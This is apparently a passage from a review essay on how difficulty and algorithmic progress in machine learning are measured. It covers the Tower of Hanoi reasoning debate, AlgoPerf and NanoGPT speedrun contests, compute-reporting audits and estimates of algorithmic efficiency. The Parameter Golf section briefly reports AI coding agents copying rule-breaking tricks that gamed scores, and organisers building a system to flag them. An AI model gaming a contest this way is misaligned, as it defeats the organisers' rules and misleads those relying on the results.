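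### Puzzles of growing size

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used the same kind of design in June 2025 to study reasoning in language models. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves n disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The team collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

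"The Illusion of Thinking" describes three regimes in a comparison of reasoning models with models that answer directly. On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse, although they had most of their token allowance left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

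Both kinds of model scored zero, a floor effect that shows they failed but not which was closer to succeeding or why. The team still saw evidence of a fundamental limit, and *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the results as support for the view that such models cannot reason reliably beyond their training data.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three people, the puzzle can be solved only for up to five pairs (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025), but the original experiments also used more pairs and counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles in a revised version of their paper, and pointed out that most models already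 failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

Lawsen also argued that the models did not have enough tokens to write out the answer. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens, and the solution for 13 takes 82,000, which is over the limit. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. The token limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before they reached the limit. He suggests that they often cut their answers short without needing to.

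Later evidence partly supports him. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles and used a panel of language models to sort the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two of the main models in the Apple study, gave up and wrote that the task exceeded their limits in 73% and 66% of their failures, respectively. The share was 11% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, many of the failures in the Apple study contained real mistakes. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255.

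The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that breaking the puzzle into smaller tasks worked for up to seven disks, but performance again collapsed at eight. A sudden collapse can result from rare errors, because one wrong move spoils the whole answer. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong completes the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% and the twelve-disk puzzle 2%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by keeping the number of disks at ten and varying how many moves the model had to write. The decline in accuracy fitted a formula for accumulating random errors. The Apple results do not fit a constant error rate, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

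Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did this with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a precise estimate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is well known and that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. The two sides therefore partly measured different abilities. Adding a disk roughly doubles the number of moves but makes each move hardly any harder to find.

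### Long calculations with and without code

The limit of about eight disks applies to certain models from early 2025 that had to write out every move. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests newer models on a task related to parity learning. The model receives a list of g known rules and 32 examples whose labels depend on those rules and one unknown rule. To find the unknown rule among 220 possible answers, it has to calculate the effect of the known rules on every example and cancel it.

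A larger g requires more calculation but no more examples. With 127 known rules, the model has to make about 4,000 small checks (32 × 127). The table gives the number of correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

| Known rules | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
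| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Without code, both models fell almost to chance between 15 and 127 rules. When they could write and run programs, they solved nearly every problem. Koplow and colleagues tested smaller models to see whether the improvement came from writing the program or running it. They left a successful program in the conversation but no longer let the model run code. Accuracy on the next problem fell to 0.4% or less, which suggests that the models needed the computer to carry out the calculation reliably.

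A collapse on long mechanical calculations does not imply a similar limit on other kinds of reasoning. Koplow and colleagues themselves cite OpenAI's reported solution of Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, as a sign that language models can reason somewhat beyond their training data. The grid also needs a third dimension for whether the model has tools, because the effect of difficulty depends on it.

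### Compression as a measure of difficulty

*ROTE* (Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari, 2026) compares architectures on tasks whose difficulty can be set. Each task is a string of letters, and its difficulty is the number of codes that LZW, a standard compression program, needs to describe it. LZW reads from left to right and adds each new combination to a dictionary so it can later write that combination as one code. For example, it turns AAAB into three codes, for A, AA and B. Before counting, the team reduces exact repetitions to a single copy, so ABABAB counts the same as AB.

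One experiment used strings with 2 to 8 different letters that needed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 codes, each repeated until it filled 3,500 characters. A model learned to predict the next character from the previous 100. It then had to write the last 100 characters, which it had not seen in training, using its own predictions as input. The experiment included 640 models of eight architectures. A repeat of the test at the highest difficulty used six architectures, all reduced to about 200,000 parameters.

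| Architecture | Parameters in main test | Median training time | Exact answers in main test | Exact answers at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.15 million | 48 seconds | 92.5% | 8 of 8 |
| Transformer with linear attention | 1.58 million | 9 seconds | 91.2% | 8 of 8 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.20 million | 75 seconds | 88.7% | 8 of 8 |
| Standard transformer | 3.69 million | 20 seconds | 61.3% | 7 of 8 |
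| RWKV (recurrent hybrid) | 1.59 million | 11 seconds | 61.3% | 5 of 8 |
| Performer (approximate attention) | 1.58 million | 88 seconds | 57.5% | 8 of 8 |

The largest model was far from the best in the main test. But Chen and colleagues used one learning rate for every architecture, so the standard transformer and Performer may have done badly because that rate did not suit them. In the equal-size test, Performer rose from last place to a tie for first, which supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the general order did not reverse.

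The four perfect scores are a ceiling effect, since even the hardest strings could not separate those architectures. Eight trials also leave much uncertainty. A model that succeeds 70% of the time has a 6% chance of getting eight out of eight, and the uncertainty is greater still because some runs used the same string.

Adding codes did not always make the problem harder. Average accuracy fell from 99.9% at 10 codes to 92.2% at 70, but the models did better at 90 codes than at 70. One reason may be that the median number of preceding characters needed to determine the next one rose only from 6.5 to 7 between those levels. Every model also had the same limit on training, so the experiment did not test how results change with the training budget. And because the withheld characters continued a pattern the model had already seen, the test measured memory more than the discovery of new rules.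 *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which models train on problems with short solutions and are then tested on problems that need many more steps.

### Tokens as a measure of difficulty

*LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a problem's difficulty by the number of tokens a language model needs to solve it. The researchers gave five open models 12 tasks from programming textbooks, such as sorting a list, with lists of 10 to 100 items. Each model wrote up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers then cut the reasoning off at different points, from 1,000 tokens upwards, and made the model answer from what it had written so far.

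This gives a curve of accuracy against the token budget, with the budget on a logarithmic scale. The complexity of a task is the share of the graph that lies above the curve:

complexity = 1 − average accuracy over the logarithmic budget range

In an invented example, a model's accuracy on one task is 0% at 1,000 tokens, 50% at 2,000, and 100% at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. Joining the points with straight lines gives an average accuracy of 75%, so the task's complexity is 0.25. If accuracy on another task is 0% up to 4,000 tokens, 50% at 8,000 and 100% at 16,000, that task's complexity is 0.75.

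The number of tokens the models used correlated only weakly with the worst-case running time of ordinary computer programs on the same tasks (rank correlation between 0.01 and 0.21). At 80 items, one model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting, which computers do quickly, than on subset sum, which has no known fast algorithm for the worst case. Sorting requires the model to write out the whole list without an error. Subset sum may have been easy because the test did not use worst-case lists, and a model can often find a solution without searching every possibility.

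Under the new measure, the models largely agreed on which tasks were complex, with an average rank correlation of 0.834. Counting the tokens they wrote gave nearly the same result, 0.836. But the new measure had a clear advantage on nine groups of questions about airline fees, basketball contracts and taxes, at 0.94 against 0.70 for counting tokens.

A single number also loses information. A task gets a complexity of 0.5 if the model solves it half the time at every budget, but also if the model always fails below 4,000 tokens and always succeeds above that. Any task the model never solves within 16,000 tokens gets a complexity of 1, whether the model would need 20,000 tokens or could never solve it.

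### Who or what should define difficulty?

A definition of difficulty based on the problem, such as the number of disks or the width of a grid, does not depend on who solves it. Researchers can fix it before the experiment and sometimes calculate how much work a method should need, as with the 2^N episodes in Deep Sea. But such definitions are poor for comparing different kinds of problems. Shojaee and colleagues found that a model could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move River Crossing, perhaps because the web has fewer examples of River Crossing. They therefore use size only to compare puzzles of the same kind.

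Human effort puts very different problems on one scale, which is useful for finding out what human work a system can do. But problems that take people more effort may not be harder for a model. Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between their measure and the difficulty labels of 200 mathematics problems. This is weak evidence about people, however, because another language model, GPT-4o, assigned the labels using guidelines for rating contest problems. The 2024 and 2025 mathematics contests give more direct evidence, since people found the 2025 contest easier but the models did worse on it.

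Defining difficulty by a model's own effort is circular if the aim is to explain or compare that model's performance. If a task counts as difficult because the model fails or needs many tokens, its difficulty cannot explain the failure. The definition can also hide progress. If a new training method halves the tokens a model needs for every task, every task counts as easier, and a graph of the model's accuracy against difficulty may look the same as before.

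Researchers can reduce the circularity by measuring difficulty with one group of models and testing another. The agreement that Wu and colleagues found makes this reasonable, although models trained on similar text may share weaknesses. A simpler way to compare two learning algorithms within one family of tasks is to plot the tokens, episodes or training time each algorithm needs against the size of the problem.

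## Contests with fixed rules and audits of published papers

People usually first read about a new learning algorithm in a paper by its inventors, who chose the baseline, the budget and the measure of success. Readers depend on the inventors to report what they used, and several groups have audited papers to see how often researchers do so. Other groups run contests in which the organisers fix the rules before anyone enters.

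### What papers report

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, sampled 60 papers from leading conferences on language processing (ACL), machine learning (NeurIPS) and computer vision (CVPR), and recorded the main contribution claimed in each. In 90% of the ACL papers, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 75% of the CVPR papers, the aim was to improve accuracy or something similar. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a new efficiency result. However, 55% of the NeurIPS papers contained theoretical results on how performance depends on the number of examples or steps. The sample was small. If each conference supplied 20 papers, a single paper changes its conference's percentage by five points.

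The same paper estimates that the computation needed to produce a result is roughly proportional to E·D·H, where E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training set and H is the number of tuning experiments. If researchers run 50 full-length trials and report the computation for only the last one, they understate the total by a factor of 50.

*Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (2022) objects to judging papers by their main contribution, because a paper about accuracy can still report the resources it used. *On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (2023) instead counted the measures that researchers reported on 20 common benchmarks, and efficiency was still uncommon. More than 80% of papers reported accuracy rather than efficiency, and on half of the benchmarks nobody reported efficiency.

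Papers that claim a speedup may measure it badly. Before rerunning six training methods, Kaddour and colleagues reviewed how earlier work had measured the gains and identified two common faults. One is plotting progress against the number of steps when the new method's steps take longer. The other is judging the baseline before its learning-rate schedule has ended. They attribute this second fault to the papers that introduced layer stacking, layer dropping, selective backprop and Sophia, which are four of the six methods. They did not count how common either fault is in the wider literature.

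More recent audits check whether papers report the hardware used. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), Chen, Bao and colleagues used a language model to search 13,921 language-processing papers for mentions of graphics chips (GPUs), the usual hardware for training. The share of papers giving both the GPU model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. The team also manually checked 240 of the papers that reported GPUs, and only 38% gave any sign of the compute consumed, such as running time or the number of runs. These details came in so many forms that the team could not convert them into a common unit.

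The resource figures that papers report are often incomplete. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, asked researchers how many GPUs they had used. For 140 papers, they could compare the answer with the published number. The two matched for 54 papers, and the true number was higher for 65 and lower for 21. Some respondents said they had left experiments out of the paper, or had used several clusters and described only the main one.

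The automated part of that study probably overstates how often papers omit the number of GPUs they used. A language model found this number in only about a sixth of roughly 6,000 papers. But in 312 papers that people also read, the model found it in 116 and the people found it in 172, so the model missed about a third of the reported numbers.

Conferences now use checklists to ask authors for much of this information. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) reprints one that includes a question about whether the paper gives enough detail about chips, memory and running time to reproduce each experiment. Under the checklist's guidelines, authors should report the compute used by each run, an estimate of the total, and whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance because some runs failed.

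Authors can comply without giving the full total. *Causal Edit Serialization* answers "Yes" but acknowledges that its recorded total omits preliminary experiments. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) answers "No" to the same question, explaining that its experiments were small and ran on a single processor or GPU. Hao and colleagues found that conferences with such requirements tend to have higher reporting rates, although those conferences may differ in other ways.

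### Who can afford a fair comparison

Better reporting does not help a researcher who lacks the chips to tune a baseline properly. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions, most of them doctoral students. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, so they depended on whatever their institution owned. They could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time. For 41%, the institution's cluster could not run a job across several machines, and only 17% said they ran pretraining experiments on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

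The respondents were recruited through social media and word of mouth, so the percentages are rough. Even so, they had far less computing than the careful studies used. The optimizer benchmark by Semenov and colleagues took roughly 30,000 chip-hours, which would occupy four chips for more than ten months. A doctoral student with four chips can propose a new optimizer but can hardly test it against ten tuned rivals. In a contest, the organisers provide the computing for those tests.

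### How AlgoPerf works

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms. Entrants supply the rule that updates the weights, decide how to pick training examples and set the batch size. They can't change the model or the data. In the first round, the organisers tested every entry on eight tasks, called workloads, using identical machines with eight V100 chips each. The workloads ranged from translation to reconstructing MRI scans. Each had a target score and a time limit. The limits were between about 2 and 22 hours, according to MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page.

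The contest had two sets of rules for tuning. Under external tuning, entrants specified one range for each hyperparameter to cover all workloads. The organisers drew five combinations of values from these ranges and counted only the time of the fastest, as if five machines had run in parallel. Under self-tuning, an entry got one run on one machine, and any time it spent adjusting its own settings counted. The organisers repeated the whole procedure five times under both sets of rules and took the median.

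An entry's score is the average of its points on eight workloads. On each workload, the entry's time is divided by the fastest entry's time to give a ratio r. A ratio of up to 4 earns (4 − r)/3 points, and a higher ratio or a missed target earns nothing. The score is equivalent to plotting the share of workloads that the entry completed within τ times the fastest time, for τ from 1 to 4, and taking the area under the curve as a fraction of the maximum.

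*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the times for the first round. Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning. Like Muon, it rescales the gradients of a whole matrix together.

| Workload | Winner's time, as a share of the limit | Fastest valid time | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ad clicks | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
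| MRI reconstruction | 0.15 | 0.13 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Images, ResNet | missed target | 0.97 | – | 0 |
| Images, vision transformer | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Speech, Conformer | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.62 | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| Molecular properties | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| Translation | 0.80 | 0.33 | 2.42 | 0.53 |

Distributed Shampoo's points average 0.78, which matches its published score. It was fastest on only two workloads and took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation, but it won because it was rarely far behind. Schedule-Free AdamW came second with 0.71, and the baseline, a tuned NAdamW, scored 0.57. On average, Distributed Shampoo trained about 28% faster than the baseline.

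Because entries were scored relative to one another, Distributed Shampoo's lead over second-placed Schedule-Free AdamW depended on another entry, CASPR Adaptive. Entries also had to train slightly altered versions of some workloads within four times the fastest time. CASPR Adaptive was so fast on the altered molecular task that Schedule-Free AdamW missed this limit and lost its points for the original task. Recalculating from the rounded times without CASPR Adaptive gives about 0.81 for Schedule-Free AdamW and 0.80 for Distributed Shampoo, effectively a tie.

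Another version of Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning contest, scoring 0.85 against the baseline's 0.82. It was about 8% faster on average than the baseline, which no other entry beat. It also trained about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven workloads both completed, even though that baseline had five attempts at finding good settings.

### What the organisers found difficult

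Entrants could write their code in either JAX or PyTorch, and the organisers had to make every workload equivalent in both. The two frameworks initialise some weights differently by default and calculate a common function slightly differently. One speech model ran twice as fast in PyTorch because its LSTM layers used specially written chip code there. Without fixes, the gaps in speed could reach 60%. The organisers reduced most of them to within 12%, but that is still larger than the winning margin under self-tuning. A narrow win over an entry in the other framework is therefore weak evidence that the winning algorithm is better.

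Scoring an external-tuning entry took about 3,469 hours on average, or 145 days on one machine, and scoring the whole round took about 49,240 hours. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping the altered workloads, shortening the time limits and repeating each test three times instead of five.

### The second set of results

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later leaderboard of 13 self-tuning entries, with four A100 chips per machine and a language model as a ninth workload. A corrected version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, reaching six of the nine targets. The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix but in practice a well-tuned AdamW, because its developers had set its slow average of past gradients to phase in over 500,000 steps and no workload ran for much more than 113,000.

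The entry that actually used the slow average came twelfth overall, but on the language model it reached the target in 27% of the time limit, compared with 38% for the baseline. A reader who trains only language models would draw a different conclusion from that result than from the overall ranking.

Muon's result depended heavily on the implementation. The JAX entry scored 0.28 and the PyTorch entry 0.42. By changing one thing at a time, the organisers traced most of the difference to hyperparameters (0.109) and much less to dividing the matrix calculations among the chips (0.017) or to the framework (0.012). A contest can measure only particular implementations of an algorithm.

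The organisers also tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four algorithms. They scored speed as the time limit divided by the time taken to reach the target, so a score of 2 means reaching the target in half the limit. For runs that missed the target, they extrapolated the learning curve to up to twice the limit.

| | NAdamW | Muon | DiLoCo | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single combination for all nine workloads | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
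| Best combination for each workload | 1.51 | 1.97 | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| Combinations averaging 0.20 or less | 70% | 71% | 1% | 85% |

Muon is the fastest of the four if a team can tune it for each task, but NAdamW is slightly faster if every task has to use the same combination of settings. DiLoCo, which wraps AdamW in a second loop that updates less often, is the slowest of the four when tuned for each task, but it almost never fails. It is the best choice for a team that can run no more than about five trials. The failure rates depend partly on the ranges of settings the organisers searched.

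### Contests that fix other things

MLPerf Training, also from MLCommons, measures the time to reach a quality target too, but leaves the hardware open. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported reaching the target for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 chips. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B took 4.46 minutes on 1,024 chips. The DeepSeek-V3 run was faster but used 276 chip-hours, compared with 76 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both runs cover only a short stretch of a complete training run. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* attributes the improvements to a more compact number format, more memory and a higher power limit. These changes matter to someone buying a data centre, but they provide almost no information about learning algorithms.

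In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. They start from a model with 124 million parameters and may change its architecture, the optimizer and the low-level code. Everyone can see and build on the current record. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Backlist (2026), a link aggregator, lists a post reporting a time of 77 seconds in June 2026. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a similar contest for models of tabular data, where the time has fallen from 74 minutes to under one minute.

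OpenAI's Parameter Golf gave entrants ten minutes on eight H100s and 16 megabytes for the model and its code, and the entry with the lowest loss won. BabyLM instead limits the training text to at most 100 million or 10 million words in its main tracks, roughly what a child might hear, and entrants' language models compete on tests of grammar and understanding. The rules did not limit compute at first, and the organisers of the 2024 round found that entries trained with more compute tended to score higher. They have since limited how many times a model may go through the text.

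| Contest | Fixed | Left free | What wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoPerf | models, data, targets, chips, tuning rules | training algorithm, batch size | shortest times across all workloads |
| MLPerf Training | tasks and quality targets | chips, their number, software | shortest time on each task |
| NanoGPT speedrun, main track | text, target loss, eight H100s | architecture, optimizer, code | shortest time |
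| NanoGPT speedrun, optimizer track | model, text, target loss | optimizer, schedule, starting weights, settings | fewest training steps |
| Parameter Golf | text, ten minutes on eight H100s, 16 MB | almost everything else | lowest loss |
| BabyLM | number of words | architecture, training method | highest test scores |

Only AlgoPerf and the optimizer track hold the model constant while entrants change the training algorithm, and only AlgoPerf also counts time. The speedrun's main track measures the combined effect of all its contributors' changes.

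### One size, one chip and one target

A contest compares learning curves at a single level of performance or a single amount of resource, chosen by the organisers. Changing that choice can change the winner. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made all the AlgoPerf targets easier by the same percentage, Muon's PyTorch entry rose from sixth place to first when the targets were 12% easier. It had narrowly missed several of the original targets, and a missed target earns no credit. This comparison has a flaw, because making the targets 10% easier makes the baseline about twenty times faster on ad-click prediction but only a quarter faster on language modelling.

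Some gains found on a small model transfer to large ones. Developers later used Muon, the third speedrun record, for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. But the speedrun could not have shown in advance which of its 77 records would transfer. A record on H100s also doesn't guarantee the same speedup on other chips, though the dependence on hardware may be modest. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* used AI models to estimate the FLOPs behind each record and found that the time fell roughly in line with the FLOPs.

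### How entrants adapt to the rules

AlgoPerf's entrants knew every target and time limit, so they could plan a learning-rate schedule of about the right length. Someone training a model on a new problem doesn't know what score is achievable or how long it will take to reach.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in which some entries kept training the model during the test, on passages already scored. The organisers allowed this but had to review such entries carefully. Most of the more than 1,000 participants used AI coding agents, and many of the 2,000 submissions were small changes to leading entries. When an entry got an unusually good score by breaking the rules, other agents sometimes copied the idea. The organisers eventually built an AI system to flag suspicious submissions.

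### Records and accumulated tuning

Each speedrun record starts from the previous one, so the leading recipe contains years of other people's adjustments. Together, the records made training about 31 times faster. METR sorted them by how original their ideas were, with help from an AI model. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, account for a factor of about 21. Since speedups multiply, the deeper ideas, including Muon, account for a factor of only about 1.5. The list of records omits failed ideas, so nobody can tell how much searching each record took.

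Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports how much experimentation went into one set of records. Two AI agents worked on the optimizer track for about two weeks. They carried out around 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips, and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% improvement. Most of their progress came from combining published methods and adjusting settings. When the company required the agents to propose only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline.

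A new optimizer that loses to such a record may still be better, because it has not had 10,000 runs of tuning. The agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, and Prime Intellect suspects that they discarded good methods as a result. The winning recipe also included components that slowed training. When the agents removed components one at a time and retuned some of the settings, the record improved by about 20 steps.

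## Estimates of algorithmic progress from past models

Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun achieved a 31-fold speedup on one small model in less than two years. Estimating progress over a decade is harder because researchers rely on models that other people built at different times. A 2023 model outperforms a 2012 one both because its learning algorithm is better and because its developers used far more compute. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by retraining old designs and by fitting formulas to published results.

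### Matching an old score with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reimplemented 15 popular image classifiers and measured the training compute needed to match AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months.

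The measured gain depends on the performance target, and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that it can vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. Suppose an old method's error rate is 10% + 30%·C^(−0.3) and a new method's is 5% + 30%·C^(−0.3), where C is compute. The old method needs 2.6 times as much compute as the new one to reach an error of 25%, and 65 times as much to reach 12%. The old method's error always stays above 10%, so the measured gain for a 9% target is infinite.

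### Fitting a formula to published results

Published results cover many more models than anyone could retrain. In the simplest analysis of these results, a tenfold increase in compute adds b points to a model's score, and a year of research adds g points at fixed compute. A year of research then raises the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(g/b).

Estimating b and g separately is difficult because compute increases over time. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and scores rise by 6.6 points a year. All three rows below fit that trend equally well.

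| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points a year from compute | Points a year from algorithms | Compute that a year of research is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 40 times |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 times |
| 9 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 times |

To choose between the rows, researchers need models that depart from the trend, such as an old model with unusually large compute or a recent one with very little.

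*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,058 papers on five tasks. On ImageNet, the compute a network used to process one image rose with about the ninth power of the inverse of its error rate, so halving the error went with about 500 times as much compute (95% interval 128 to about 15,000 times). For training compute, estimated roughly as the number of chips times their speed and running time, the exponent was about 14.

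In Thompson and colleagues' theoretical best case, training compute grows with the fourth power of the reduction in error. Halving the error takes at least four times as many examples, and the number of parameters has to grow by the same factor. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows at least 16-fold. In practice, compute rose much more steeply, which suggested to them that large improvements might still be possible.

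When they added the year as a variable in their ImageNet analysis, they found that three years of algorithmic improvement was worth about a tenfold increase in compute, or a 2.2-fold increase each year. They warned that this estimate might apply mostly to models behind the frontier, and that finding better algorithms might itself have required more compute.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) fitted a more detailed formula, based on scaling laws, to about a hundred image classifiers. According to Epoch AI's summary, better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over the seven years that Hernandez and Brown studied, a nine-month doubling time implies a 650-fold gain, with an interval from 10-fold to 2-million-fold. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold result falls within that interval, but the interval is so wide that this is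 only weak evidence that the two estimates agree.

Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the credit between algorithms, compute and data using Shapley values. This method starts from an old model, switches its inputs one at a time to a newer model's levels, and averages each input's contribution over every possible order. Algorithms and compute each got about 45% of the credit, and data got about 10%.

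Anson Ho and colleagues extended the approach to hundreds of language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while compute grew by seven orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues quote the yearly rate as 2.83-fold, but a 22,000-fold gain over eleven years averages about 2.5-fold a year.

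Whitfill (2025) objected that developers choose how much compute to use, and that their choice may depend on how good their algorithm is. This can bias estimates of algorithmic progress in either direction. If developers with better algorithms train larger models, an analyst will attribute part of the algorithms' effect to compute. If they use the better algorithms to save compute, the analyst will attribute too much of the improvement to time. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argues that correcting for such bias may reduce the estimated progress by about an order of magnitude.

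Other estimates vary at least as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of around three or four times a year, though one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is inferred from falling prices. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 to 60 times a year. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and combines the results partly with subjective weights.

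According to Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, relaxing some assumptions could change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Records of past models are good evidence that algorithms improved a great deal, but they provide little information about the exact rate or which innovations were responsible.

### Removing innovations from a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small modern Transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The components included the activation function (the formula applied to each neuron's output), the way the model represents word order, the rescaling of numbers between layers, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer. They measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss for each variant.

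Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference, while the optimizer and the rescaling mattered most. All the improvements together, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Multiplying the speedups claimed in different papers can therefore overestimate total progress.

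Some innovations were too hard to test in this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### The growing gap between LSTMs and Transformers

Innovations that help more at larger scales could explain the missing factor. To check, the team trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and "retro" Transformers at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The retro version had four older components, including its activation function and learning-rate schedule. The team tuned the learning rate in the same way for each model family and fitted power laws to the best results.

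The two kinds of Transformer had almost the same scaling exponent, so the later refinements helped by about the same factor at every size tested. The choice between Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent also made no clear difference to the exponent. The LSTM's curve was flatter, so its disadvantage grew from 7.9-fold at a loss target of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. At the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the fitted curves imply a gap of about 77-fold. Ho's group had attributed a 60-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

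The second scale-dependent change is the move from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data to the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change using published scaling laws. They assumed that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but admit that for many models, nobody knows whether they did.

They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a notable model of 2023.

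| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining factor of 6.5 in Ho's estimate might come from data, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

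On this account, a team with little compute has gained far less from a decade of research than a large company has. At 10^16 FLOPs, the total algorithmic improvement could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume from ten years of better hardware.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

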